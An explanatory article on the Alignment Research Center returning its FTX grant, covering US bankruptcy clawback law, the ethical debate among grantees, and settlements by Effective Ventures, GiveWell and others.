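# The Alignment Research Center's return of its FTX grant, and what other AI safety grantees did

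## FTX's grants and the law on taking them back

In 2022 the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that researches AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November. ARC believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and in 2024 it returned the grant, less legal and administrative expenses. Hundreds of other organisations had also received FTX money, and some had spent it by the time FTX failed. American bankruptcy law applied to all of them, and it sometimes allows a bankrupt company to take back a gift from a recipient who did nothing wrong.

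### FTX, the Future Fund and ARC

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in May 2019, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* that the CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, filed against him. Alameda secretly drew on the deposits that FTX held for its customers. In November 2022 a news report about the ties between the two companies set off more withdrawals than FTX could meet. FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware, most of them on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

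The bankrupt companies, under their new management, are called "the estate". The estate gathers assets and pays creditors, who are everyone the companies owed money, including customers with deposits on the exchange. Smaller customers of one FTX company eventually got about 120 per cent of their claims, including interest, according to PwC's *Announcement* (2025).

FTX had publicly promised at least 1 per cent of its fee revenue to a charity, the FTX Foundation. The foundation's grant programme for the long-term future, the FTX Future Fund, opened on 28 February 2022 with a plan to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) put the safe development of AI first among its areas of interest. The fund's staff quit less than nine months later, in the week of the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*,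 Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and doubted the legitimacy of FTX's business.

In June 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022) reported 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million, in its first four months. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of these but only about $20 million, or 15 per cent of the money. Sixty of the 76 came through "regranting", in which the fund gave discretionary budgets to more than 100 outsiders and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Of the $132 million, $109 million went to 41 awards of $500,000 or more, and about $2 million went to the 119 awards under $50,000.

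By the time FTX collapsed, the sum earmarked for AI safety had grown to $30 million, including ARC's $1.25 million, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a December 2022 article that draws on New York Times reporting. The article also reports that $530 million was given or promised to more than 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of that was FTX's investment in the AI company Anthropic, for which FTX received shares.

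Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, founded ARC in 2021 and was running it when the grant arrived. ARC's work was mostly theoretical. Its central problem, which it called "eliciting latent knowledge", is how to train a model so that its answers match the information it holds internally, even when people cannot check them. A small team at ARC also tested models for dangerous abilities and later became the separate evaluator METR.

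The donor's legal identity turned out to matter. Many grants came from FTX Foundation, Inc., later renamed FTX Philanthropy, a nonprofit corporation that never joined the bankruptcy but had little money of its own. *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), by an independent lawyer whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review investigations into FTX, describes grants funded from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's. Other FTX entities also donated directly. A grantee might therefore have a letter from a charity that looked solvent, while the money itself had left an Alameda account the same day.

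### Preference claims

Recovery of money that a company paid out before its bankruptcy goes by the name "clawback". Two kinds of claim were in play.

A preference claim lets a bankrupt company's estate undo a payment that favoured one creditor over others. For example, a company about to fail may pay one supplier in full and leave the others with almost nothing. Recovering the payment lets all the creditors share the loss. The US Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 547* (2024) sets the conditions. The payment must have been made to a creditor, or for a creditor's benefit, and for an "antecedent debt", meaning one the company already owed. The company must have been insolvent at the time, which the court presumes for the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. The payment must fall within those 90 days, or within a year before the filing if the creditor was an insider. It must also have given the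 creditor more than it would have received in a liquidation. For a filing on 11 November 2022, the 90 days reach back to 13 August.

Opinions differed in the first week on whether a gift could be recovered as a preference. The managing counsel of Open Philanthropy, another large funder of AI safety work, told grantees that the estate would probably ask for all or part of anything FTX had paid since about 11 August. A reader replied that lawyers he had consulted thought preference claims against Future Fund grantees "very unlikely". Another commenter pointed out that both could be right, since a demand letter is easy to send and doesn't show who would win in court.

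The sceptics have the better case on the text of section 547. The law firm Cooley describes an antecedent debt as an old debt, in contrast with cash on delivery or in advance. A donor who gives money to a research group is not paying off an old debt. But if the donor had signed a binding grant agreement in, say, June and paid an instalment in September, the grantee may by then have been a creditor. Grantees with firm contracts were therefore more exposed to preference claims than those who received a plain donation, which is an odd result but follows from the purpose of the rule.

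The estate's later conduct also supports this conclusion. FTX Philanthropy paid $185,000 to the Goodly Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI, on 17 October 2022, 25 days before the bankruptcy. When the estate sued Goodly, it did not plead a preference even for that payment. The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* lists only fraudulent transfer claims and a claim for unjust enrichment.

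### Fraudulent transfer claims

The serious danger for grantees lay in the US Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 548*, which reaches back two years, to 11 November 2020 in FTX's case. That covers the Future Fund's whole life. The estate can win in either of two ways:

- *Actual intent.* The company made the payment "with actual intent to hinder, delay, or defraud" its creditors. The intent at issue is the payer's. The recipient's state of mind is no part of the test.
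- *Constructive fraud.* The company got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time, or became so through the payment. (Some other forms of financial weakness, such as unreasonably small capital, will do instead of insolvency.) Nobody need have intended anything.

According to the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, the estate must prove intent to defraud by clear and convincing evidence, but it only has to show that insolvency was more likely than not. The law does not presume insolvency here, although it does in a preference case.

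Section 548 lets a recipient who took money in good faith and for value keep it, up to the value they gave the bankrupt company. A grantee usually meets only the good-faith condition. Someone who innocently sold FTX a $100,000 computer for $150,000 could keep $100,000. If someone innocently accepted a $150,000 gift, the defence would protect none of it, because they gave FTX nothing in return. The statute defines "value" as property or the satisfaction or securing of a debt. Good AI research may be worth a great deal to the world, but it doesn't add to the assets available to creditors.

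It is risky for a grantee to argue that FTX got a better reputation in return for its grants, because the estate built its own case on the same fact. In a suit against former FTX executives, its lawyers alleged that the foundation "served little purpose other than to enhance the public stature of Defendants" (Fortune, 2023). In the Goodly case, in February 2026, the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware accepted a version of this as sufficient to plead actual intent. Chief Judge Karen Owens reasoned that donations improved the insiders' public image, which helped them hide the fraud and attract the outside money they needed to cover the shortfall in FTX's accounts.

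Goodly had also argued that its grants, $685,000 in all, came from a charity outside the bankruptcy and so were never FTX's property. Owens rejected this too. The estate alleged that FTX insiders controlled both the companies and the charity, and that the money passed through the charity to Goodly on the same day. She dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because the complaint contained no facts to suggest that Goodly was anything other than an innocent recipient, but she let the fraudulent transfer claims proceed. At this early stage, a court must assume that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true, so the ruling determines which claims the estate may try to prove and does not decide whether Goodly must pay.

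Even if a court treats the foundation as a separate first recipient, the grantee may still have to repay the grant. Once a court has set a transfer aside, *11 U.S.C. § 550* lets the estate recover the property or its value from the first recipient and from later ones, except later recipients who gave value in exchange. Because the estate can recover the property's value, a grantee that has spent the whole grant on salaries can still be liable.

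### The protection for charitable gifts

Congress tried to shield charities in 1998 with the Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act, which amended section 548. Bankruptcy Practice's *Section 6.35 Immunity for Charitable Gifts* (2015) summarises the change as a bar on challenging good-faith charitable contributions as fraudulent transfers. On that summary alone, grantees would seem fully protected.

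The text is much narrower. It exempts a contribution to a qualifying charity if the gift is no more than 15 per cent of the donor's gross annual income, or if a larger gift fits the donor's usual practice. However, the US Code requires the contribution to be "made by a natural person", and FTX Trading, Alameda and the foundation were all corporations. A grantee could try to argue that Bankman-Fried himself was the real donor, but the estate's position was that he had been giving away the companies' money. The exemption also applies only to constructive fraud, so a gift that meets every condition can still be challenged if the donor meant to defraud creditors. Many individual grantees could not use the exemption at all because they were not charities.

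Section 544 of the Code also allows the estate to take over a claim that a creditor would have had under state law, commonly to pursue transfers older than two years, as *Enhancing the Estate* explains. The longer period made no difference for Future Fund grants, because the oldest was about nine months old at the bankruptcy.

### An example: $1.25 million paid in spring 2022

Take a grant of ARC's size and suppose that the money arrived on 15 April 2022, 210 days before the filing.

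1. The preference claim fails on the date alone. The window opened on 13 August, four months too late, and a plain gift would have paid no old debt anyway.
2. The payment falls well inside the two years of section 548, so the estate can bring a fraudulent transfer claim.
3. For constructive fraud, the value FTX received is zero or close to it. The estate must still prove that FTX was insolvent in April 2022. In its suit against the rival exchange Binance it alleged that FTX was insolvent on its balance sheet by early 2021, as White, in *Not just one bad apple*, reports. If a court agreed, that would cover this grant and every other one the Future Fund made.
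4. The grantee acted in good faith but gave FTX no value, so the defence protects $0 of the $1.25 million. The charity exemption fails because the donor was a company.
5. The estate can ask for the full $1.25 million or its equivalent. If the grantee has spent $800,000 by then, it has $450,000 left and a possible judgment for the whole.

This is the best case for the estate. In practice, the estate would have to trace the money, pay lawyers to prove insolvency, and collect from an organisation that may have few assets. These difficulties gave both sides a reason to settle.

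### Why grantees did not simply send the money back

On 19 December 2022 the estate announced a process for voluntary returns, with an e-mail address for people who wanted to repay (the date is from Debevoise's *Can Crypto Debtors Claw Back Pre-Bankruptcy Transfers?* (2023)). The estate said it was responding to recipients who had asked how to give money back. In the same announcement, quoted in Eyewitness News' *FTX debtors want donations back, SBF to be arraigned next week*, it said it intended to sue those who did not return funds, with interest from the day it filed suit. It also warned that giving an equal sum to another charity would not protect recipients, so a grantee who gave its FTX money to a malaria charity could have to pay the same amount again to the estate. The estate sent letters in early 2023 that set 28 February as the date for repayment, according to Crowdfund Insider's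 *FTX Debtors Send Messages to Recipients of “Avoidable” Donations*.

Molly (2022), the Open Philanthropy counsel who had written the first guidance, thought the process might suit people who urgently wanted to repay. But she called it "crucial" to get a release in exchange, meaning the estate's signed promise not to pursue the grantee again for the same money, and she strongly advised seeing a bankruptcy lawyer first. Commenters on her post noticed that the foundation that had paid many of them was not in bankruptcy, so it was unclear who had the right to the money. One answered that FTX's companies could probably claim against the foundation and then trace the money to its grantees, in which case the estate would be the right payee. That was plausible but not certain, and a grantee who repaid the estate without a release risked a second claim.

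Waiting cost grantees little, at least at first. A commenter under Molly's post observed that interest would run only from the date of a lawsuit, so none would build up while a grantee sought legal advice. The same discussion cited the bankruptcy of Bernard Madoff's investment firm, whose trustee had dropped or declined to bring 533 claims because of hardship and had accepted about 58 per cent from Hadassah, a charity that runs a hospital. FTX's estate was not obliged to be as lenient, but a grantee that returned the full sum in December 2022 gave up any chance of similar treatment.

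### Whom the estate pursued

The examiner's report gives the best overall account of the estate's efforts. The estate's lawyers gave Cleary a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They and a second law firm had contacted over 300 nonprofits, which together had received more than $200 million. They pursued the largest donations first, then the next largest, and left the small ones to the second firm. They concluded that pursuing the smallest any further would probably cost more than it recovered. This was sensible for the Future Fund's awards, because those under $50,000 made up 45 per cent of the total by number but under 2 per cent by value.

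According to the estate's own lawyers, by March 2024 it had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation, though some of this involved fairly hard bargaining. These nonprofits were about a sixth of the organisations the estate had contacted, and the money was roughly a third of what all the contacted organisations had received. The total doesn't show what share of its grant each nonprofit returned. When recipients were less cooperative, the lawyers used a bankruptcy procedure to demand documents and testimony, and in one case they asked the court to compel an answer.

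The report offered small grantees only limited reassurance. After it was published, Molly wrote that she knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and that she did not know where the lawyers set the cutoff for "smallest".

The estate sued some of the grantees who had not settled. It filed against Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, in May 2024, and the docket on PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists the case under section 548. Section 546 of the Code generally allows two years from the bankruptcy filing to bring a clawback suit, which is separate from the two years before the filing that section 548 covers. For FTX, the deadline to sue fell in November 2024. White counted more than thirty suits that the estate filed in a few days that month, several of them against nonprofits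 and political groups. The complaint against Goodly is dated 8 November, three days before the second anniversary of the bankruptcy. A demand letter did not extend the deadline, so once it passed, a grantee in the United States who had received only letters and had not signed an agreement to extend the time was very likely free to keep the money.

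## ARC's decision and the reasons it gave

Within about a month of FTX's bankruptcy, ARC publicly committed to returning its grant, even though on legal grounds alone a grantee at the end of 2022 had good reason to wait.

ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) is a note of three short paragraphs, to which ARC added one sentence in 2024. It is unsigned and has no exact date. The best evidence of who wrote it and when is *If you received FTX grant money you should return it*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. One commenter quoted the note's opening lines and attributed them to Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. The quotation places the grant "earlier this year", where ARC's page now has "earlier in 2022", so the text dates from 2022. Another commenter praised ARC's decision and remarked that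 prosecutors had not yet charged any FTX executive. Bankman-Fried was arrested on 12 December, according to Timelines' *Timeline of FTX collapse*. Since the note also refers to the bankruptcy proceedings, which began on 11 November, ARC almost certainly published it between those two dates.

### What ARC promised

ARC wrote that the $1.25 million "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that it therefore intended to return the money to them. "If not legally" could mean that the money might also belong to them legally, or that it did not. Either way, ARC prudently admitted no legal debt.

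A forum commenter described a risk for less careful grantees. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher received $100,000, spent $50,000, owes $15,000 in tax on the grant and pays a lawyer $10,000 to negotiate. The estate might well accept the remaining $25,000. But if she has already written to the estate that all $100,000 rightfully belongs to its creditors, the estate's lawyers can produce her letter in court and demand more. ARC's public promise carried some of this risk too, but ARC still had most of its grant.

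FTX's creditors included both its customers and investment firms that had bought customers' claims for a few cents on the dollar. People on the forum disagreed about what anyone owed these firms. One writer thought that a buyer takes over the seller's moral claim along with the legal one, because the sale gave the customer cash at once and moved the risk to someone willing to bear it. Another answered that the person FTX had harmed gains nothing when the buyer gets more. ARC did not distinguish between customers and firms, and could hardly have done so in practice, since a grantee who repays the estate has no say in which creditor gets the money.

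ARC promised to return the whole grant, although it had already spent part of it. It said only that it hadn't spent "most of the money", so it still held more than $625,000 and would have to make up the rest from other funds. Some of the harshest critics of grantees ended up asking for less. The outsider who started the forum thread first demanded "all of the money" from everybody, but conceded in the discussion that it was too much to ask grantees to return what they had already spent.

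ARC said it would set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly, which it expected might take some time. It did not promise a return date. Waiting was sensible because the estate had not yet opened its process for voluntary returns, and paying early could have exposed ARC to a second claim.

ARC called its decision "particularly straightforward" because most of the money was unspent and other supporters, whom it did not name, were happy to fill the gap. According to Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022), Open Philanthropy recommended in November 2022 giving ARC $1.25 million over two years for general support, the same amount as FTX's grant. The match may be a coincidence, since Open Philanthropy had already supported ARC in March 2022 and Good Ventures does not describe the November grant as a replacement for FTX's money. The grant does show that ARC had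 a large source of income other than FTX at about the time it made its promise.

Both of ARC's reasons concern how much returning the money would cost ARC, not who owned it. Someone who learns that her car is stolen has to give it back whether or not she can afford another. ARC seems to have seen this difficulty, because it added that the moral question was "more complex" for organisations that had poorer prospects of raising more money and had already spent their FTX grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have taken on. It did not say how those organisations should answer the question.

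### The dispute over spent and unspent money

In a forum post on 12 November, the day after the bankruptcy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, had compared researchers who had taken FTX's money and done the work to a power company that had supplied FTX with electricity. Nobody expects a power company to refund its customer's payments when the customer turns out to be a fraud, and he thought the same applied to the researchers. He wanted to stop blameless people from harming themselves financially out of guilt.

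The comparison works fairly well for finished work. FTX didn't benefit directly from AI research as it would from electricity, but the grantee gave up months of labour in good faith and, if it had to repay the money, would be worse off than if FTX had never offered the grant. However, the comparison supports returning money that is still unspent. If a customer pays for a year's electricity in advance with stolen money and the theft is discovered after a month, the power company has not earned the payment for the other eleven months. Yudkowsky wrote that grantees had no obligation to return funding, "especially" when they had already rendered the service, so he apparently meant his argument to apply somewhat beyond finished work. A Q&A on the forum then quoted him to grantees in general.

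A reply on the forum treated unspent money as a separate and much simpler case. Its writer argued that FTX had no right to give the money away, so grantees could not rely on any plan they had agreed with FTX for using it. Without the grant, the money would have stayed in FTX's accounts and gone to creditors through the bankruptcy. The writer concluded that grantees should keep what they had left in an ordinary deposit account, uninvested, until the official process could collect it.

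The argument in *If you received FTX grant money you should return it* centred on two analogies. In the first, a robber tosses you a wallet and runs off, and seconds later the owner arrives and explains what happened. You did nothing wrong by catching the wallet, but now that you know it was stolen, you can't keep it. An opponent proposed a student who learns, two weeks into college, that the Libyan dictator Gaddafi paid for her scholarship. She has arranged her life around the money and may have to leave college if she gives it back. The same commenter asked whether an organisation with ten researchers that had already spent millions of FTX's dollars should dismiss everyone and go bankrupt trying to repay the money.

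These analogies conflict less than they appear to, because they fit different grantees. The person holding the wallet has made no plans that depend on the money. ARC was close to that position, since it still had most of its grant and had other donors available. The student is more like a researcher who quit a job to do a year of work funded by an FTX grant. Even that researcher has a weaker case for keeping money she has neither spent nor committed.

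What counted as unspent wasn't always obvious. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow’s Mite*, a blogger who had received two grants totalling $33,000 in the summer of 2022 wrote that she had about 20 per cent, or $6,600, left when the theft came out. She said the remainder wasn't hers and she didn't want it, but she could not get the estate to respond. She thought grantees should return money that was truly left over, but not money they needed for salaries, taxes or the cost of moving. Tax could also reduce what was left. A commenter under *Process for returning FTX funds announced* suspected that a self-employed grantee might owe Social Security and Medicare taxes on a 2022 grant and get no matching relief for repaying it in a later year.

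The outsider in the thread also brought up criminal law, which in many places makes it an offence to keep property that you know was stolen. His example was Erika Girardi, whose husband, a California lawyer, had bought her $750,000 earrings with his clients' money. A bankruptcy judge had ruled that she must give them up, and accepted the trustee's argument that her refusal, after she learned where the money came from, was potentially a crime. Her appeal was still pending. The comparison with FTX's grantees was weak, because a court can trace a single object like the earrings to a theft, but in 2022 nobody could yet show which of FTX's dollars had paid for which grant.

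Some people drew a different conclusion from that uncertainty. One commenter agreed that grantees should try not to spend FTX's money, but thought spending it was better than shutting down an organisation or defaulting on its debts. He doubted that customers were entitled to all of it. He argued that FTX and Alameda had also made money honestly, so perhaps only part of each grant counted as stolen and a fair repayment might be something like 20 per cent. He also feared that much of the money grantees returned would go to legal fees, the government of the Bahamas or institutional investors. Others suggested that FTX had been a legitimate business until the cryptocurrency Luna crashed in May 2022, which would mean that earlier grants had not come from stolen money.

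The writer who had argued for setting money aside replied that FTX had mixed customers' deposits with its own money from the start, and had kept such poor accounts that it never had honest profits to give away. He also thought grantees should not second-guess the court on fees, because the owners of the money had not entrusted them with that decision. Later events mostly support his view. The estate later alleged that FTX was already insolvent when the Future Fund opened, and although the estate's lawyers and advisers cost hundreds of millions of dollars, they did not use up the creditors' money.

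A few people went further and said that grantees should return nothing unless the law required it, because the projects would do more good with the money than the average FTX customer. Critics replied that the same reasoning could have justified taking the deposits. One critic asked whether people willing to let a customer's savings fall for this research had first cut their own savings to the same level. He also asked whether anyone would defend the grants if FTX had given them to opera companies.

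ARC did not make this argument about its own research, though it could have. Its position was closest to the reply about unspent money, since it held that the grant belonged to others and left the method of repayment to the bankruptcy process. It did not try to keep part of the grant on the grounds that some of FTX's money might have been honest. Its position was compatible with Yudkowsky's conclusion about money that other grantees had already spent, but ARC did not endorse that conclusion.

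By January 2023, some charities had agreed to return their FTX money, some had already spent it, and others were waiting for the law to become clearer, according to CryptoSlate's *FTX attempting to recover millions donated to charities*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

### Whether customers were made whole

ARC said that it might change its decision if unexpected revelations changed the situation, for example "if customers and creditors are unexpectedly made whole". Full repayment seemed unlikely in late 2022. Investors were buying customers' claims for about 5 to 8 cents on the dollar, and John J. Ray III, who ran FTX during the bankruptcy, said that the estate would not be able to recover all the losses.

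In early 2024 the estate's lawyers told the bankruptcy court that they expected to pay customers and other general creditors in full, though they called this an objective, not a guarantee. By May the estate expected to have up to $16.3 billion to distribute, and it owed about $11 billion to customers and other non-governmental creditors. Its plan would pay most customers about 118 per cent of their accounts' value on the day of the bankruptcy, and some creditors as much as 142 per cent. Payments began in February 2025, and smaller customers of one FTX company got about what the plan had forecast.

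Most of the improvement came from a rise in cryptocurrency prices, and some from the sale of assets such as FTX's stake in Anthropic. Money from grantees made little difference. The money the estate had collected from nonprofits by March 2024 was less than 0.5 per cent of the $16.3 billion. ARC's entire grant, spread across $11 billion of claims, would have given a customer with a $10,000 claim an extra $1.14.

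The percentages also make the result look better than it was, because the estate fixed each claim at the dollar value of the customer's holdings in November 2022, when crypto prices were very low. Suppose a customer held coins worth $10,000 then, and the same coins were worth $30,000 by the time the estate paid. At 118 per cent she gets $11,800, which is $18,200 less than she would have had if FTX had kept her coins. A customer who held dollars got everything back, with some compensation for the delay. Whether customers were made whole, a phrase ARC had not defined, depends on what they had deposited and on whether one counts in dollars or in coins.

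Repaying customers in full would not have shown that the grants were legitimate, either. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who presided over Bankman-Fried's criminal case, compared the argument that customers would be repaid to excusing a man who robs the Federal Reserve, spends the money on lottery tickets and happens to win. On this view, FTX had no right to give the money away, even if a later recovery meant that customers needed it less.

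### The return in 2024

In the sentence it added in 2024, ARC wrote that it had returned the grant to the estate, "less legal and administrative expenses". The sentence does not include the amount or the month, so ARC may have paid before or after the May plan. It also does not include a reason for going ahead when the estate expected to repay customers in dollars.

ARC had said that it "may" change its decision, so it was free to return the grant whatever happened to FTX's customers. It may also have thought that customers who lost their coins at the bottom of the market had not been made whole, or that money from a fraud should be returned regardless.

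Another possible reason was that repaying the grant in exchange for a release would have ended the risk of a lawsuit. Eric Monzo, a bankruptcy lawyer at Morris James, suggested in early 2024 that some clawbacks might in theory go away if the estate repaid its creditors in full, since it would have less to gain from cases that did not involve fraud. But the estate sued other grantees later that year, so relying on this would have been risky.

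ARC did not say in its note whether the estate demanded the money or gave it a release. The legal expenses don't settle this, because a grantee needed a lawyer even to return money voluntarily. The timing of ARC's promise supports its stated moral reason, because ARC almost certainly made the promise before the estate first publicly threatened to sue. By 2024 ARC's moral view and its legal interest both favoured repayment, and the outcome doesn't show how much each contributed.

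Because ARC deducted its expenses, the estate received less than the $1.25 million ARC had promised. If the money belonged to customers all along, they in effect paid for ARC's lawyers, and ARC arguably should have covered the cost from its other funds. But ARC had these expenses only because FTX gave away money it had no right to give. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, made a similar deduction in its own settlement.

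## Grantees that repaid without a lawsuit

ARC took more than a year to return its money, but the Topos Institute, a small centre for mathematical research, began within days of FTX's collapse. The Future Fund's regranting programme had awarded it $30,000 in August 2022 towards the cost of an event. According to its *Statement on Topos and the FTX Foundation* (2022), dated 19 November, the institute had already started to return the full sum. Repaying this early, without a legal release, carried a slight risk, but the sum was only $30,000. Grantees that had received millions moved more slowly, hired lawyers and bargained over what they would get in return.

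### Effective Ventures

By far the largest of these repayments came from Effective Ventures (EV), a pair of charities, one American and one British. EV was a fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received and held money for projects without their own legal status. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024) lists eleven projects that EV housed in November 2022. They included the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the effective altruism movement's conferences and forum, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours. Some projects worked directly on AI safety or funded it. The Centre for the Governance of AI did policy research, BlueDot Impact ran courses, and EA Funds managed the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to AI safety researchers among others.

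In December 2023, Zachary Robinson, chief executive of the American charity, announced in *EV updates* (2023) that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, puts the British charity's share at $4,246,503, so the American charity paid $22,540,000. The two payments together were more than a third of the examiner's total of about $70 million for all nonprofits.

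The estate had asked the bankruptcy court to approve the American settlement in November 2023, as Cameron (2023), in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*, reported. Habryka, in *Habryka's quick takes*, drew other grantees' attention to the court filing, and a reader there gave a rough breakdown of the American charity's money by project:

| Project | Approximate sum |
|---|---|
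| Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview Philanthropy | $18.5 million (what remains after the other three) |
| Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented school students | $2.5 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $750,000 |
| Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income | $750,000 |

The Long-Term Future Fund, which has the closest connection to AI safety research, accounted for about 3 per cent. Longview, which advises large donors, also directed some money to AI safety, but most of what EV repaid was probably not meant for AI research.

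FTX had promised more than it paid. Fortune (2022) reported Future Fund awards of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview. The $28.9 million total is more than the two EV charities received from FTX in 2022 for all their projects, so some of the money apparently never arrived. Robinson's 2024 account called it "embarrassing" that some projects had spent money the FTX Foundation had only promised. Those projects were in effect spending EV's general reserves, which EV had not assigned to them. When FTX failed, EV lost millions in funding it was counting on and faced a claim for the millions it had already received.

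The British charity could repay easily. It told its regulator on 19 November 2022 that it held £3.3 million and $300,000 of FTX money, which at that month's exchange rate was close to the sum it later returned. Its trustees set the money aside and obtained a "defence against money laundering" from the National Crime Agency. This clearance lets people deal with property they suspect may be the proceeds of crime without committing an offence.

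How much of FTX's money the American charity still had is less clear. Robinson wrote that it took time to work out even how much EV held, because staff had to establish which charity had received what, which companies counted as FTX and how much the projects had spent. When he announced the settlement, he said that every dollar EV paid had originally come either from FTX or from another donor who knew it would be used for the settlement and supported that. He did not name these donors or give their share. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. EV also assured people that new donations would not go to the estate, and that it would not use money already given to a specific project unless FTX had given it. The other donors therefore covered whatever FTX money EV had already spent, and what they paid was no longer available for new charitable work.

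### Why EV repaid the full amount

A commenter on Habryka's post who had read the filing thought EV's American charity most likely had no viable defence for keeping the money it received in 2022. That fits the law, since EV had given FTX nothing of value in return.

In return for EV paying in full, the estate dropped its claim to another $2.7 million or so that EV's American charity had received in 2018 and 2019. That claim was weaker than the one EV paid. Nearly all the money dated from 2018, before FTX existed. The commenter pointed out that most of the 2018 payments fell outside the four-year period that mattered, and that Alameda's insolvency would be much harder to prove for 2018 than for 2022. The 2019 payments were too small to be worth a lawsuit. In all, the American charity returned about 89 per cent of everything it had ever received from FTX.

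EV had other reasons to avoid a trial. One of its trustees, Nick Beckstead, had been chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another, William MacAskill, had been an unpaid adviser to FTX's Future Fund. After the bankruptcy, both stayed out of EV's discussions about FTX, and they later left its boards. EV hired the law firm Mintz to investigate, partly to prepare for possible legal action. The legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000. Mintz interviewed dozens of people, reviewed tens of thousands of documents and found no evidence that anyone at EV had known of the fraud. A trial would still have kept EV's links to FTX in the news for months. The commenter thought it plausible that EV expected to save money by fighting but decided that the damage to its reputation would outweigh the savings.

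EV's structure also made a lawsuit more dangerous. Its projects had separate budgets and leaders, but each charity was a single legal entity, so a claim over one project's grant could affect projects that had never taken FTX's money. A settlement removed that threat and let all of them raise funds again. Robinson announced the settlement and, the same day, announced that EV would turn its projects into independent organisations, which he expected to take one or two years.

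The Charity Commission, the British regulator, does not seem to have forced EV to repay the money. It opened an inquiry in December 2022, but reported that it took no part in the settlement talks and that EV told it of the decision afterwards. EV had taken independent legal advice. The Commission criticised how EV had handled conflicts of interest before FTX's collapse, but concluded that the trustees had acted diligently after it.

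### People and groups that EV had paid

EV had used some of FTX's money to make its own grants. Section 550 of the Bankruptcy Code in principle allowed the estate to pursue those recipients too. According to the commenter's summary, the estate acknowledged in its filing that suing many of the smaller recipients would cost more than it would recover, and that they might have additional defences.

The commenter took this to refer to the protection for later recipients who give value in good faith. It may help them more than it helps direct grantees, who had to show that FTX got something of value. For later recipients, courts usually look at what they gave to whoever paid them. A researcher who did work that EV commissioned could argue that EV got what it paid for. Someone who received a plain grant would have a weaker argument.

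After EV returned everything it had received in 2022, the estate had nothing left to claim from the people EV had paid out of it, because Section 550 allows the estate to recover the same transfer only once. Without the repayment, a student who had lived for a year on $40,000 of that money might have had a decent defence, but she would have needed a lawyer to make it. Protecting such recipients was a good reason for EV to repay in full, whatever it thought of its own chances in court.

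### Terms for smaller grants

GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on health in poor countries and is not an AI safety group, bought similar protection on better terms. FTX had given money to an intermediary, the New Venture Fund, which granted $1.5 million of it to GiveWell. In May 2022 GiveWell gave the money to the charities it rates highest, so it had none of it left when FTX failed.

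The estate proposed that GiveWell and the intermediary each repay half of the $1.5 million, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell agreed and paid $625,000 in May 2024, which was its $750,000 share less a $125,000 deduction. If the intermediary paid the same, the estate recovered about 83 per cent of the grant. GiveWell used its unrestricted funds, which donors had given without specifying a use. In return, the charities that had received the $1.5 million no longer had to fear a claim.

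These terms may also explain ARC's return. ARC repaid its grant in the same year "less legal and administrative expenses", almost exactly the deduction the estate offered GiveWell. If this was a standard offer, ARC probably paid under a negotiated settlement rather than choosing the deduction itself. That would weaken the complaint that ARC used customers' money for its own lawyers, since the customers' representatives would have agreed to the deduction.

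The estate had good reason to be flexible about smaller sums. A commenter on EV's announcement estimated that the estate's senior lawyers charged $2,000 an hour and its junior lawyers $750 to $1,000. At those rates, a senior lawyer's fees would equal a $50,000 grant after 25 hours, long before a case came to trial. The commenter, who had no inside information, expected these fees to affect the deals that smaller grantees got.

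The estate did not waive a claim just because the recipient had already used the money. CarbonPlan, a nonprofit that studies climate policy, received $200,000 from FTX's charity in the summer of 2021. It had not asked for the donation or agreed to accept it, but after some hesitation it kept the money and spent much of it on research into the problems of trading carbon offsets on blockchains. At the end of December 2023, the estate's lawyers wrote to ask for the money back. Six weeks later, Freeman (2024) announced in *We're returning our unsolicited donation from FTX* that CarbonPlan would return it on the advice of its lawyers and board. He called the loss painful for a small nonprofit but said that the effect on its work was minimal. He did not argue, as Yudkowsky had for AI researchers, that grantees were entitled to keep money for work they had finished.

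The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers who study threats to humanity's survival, also returned its FTX funds after settlement proceedings. It posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum because many readers there had received FTX money and might face the same demand. The post doesn't include the sum or the terms. One reader called the repayment a good decision ethically and strategically.

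### The Center for AI Safety

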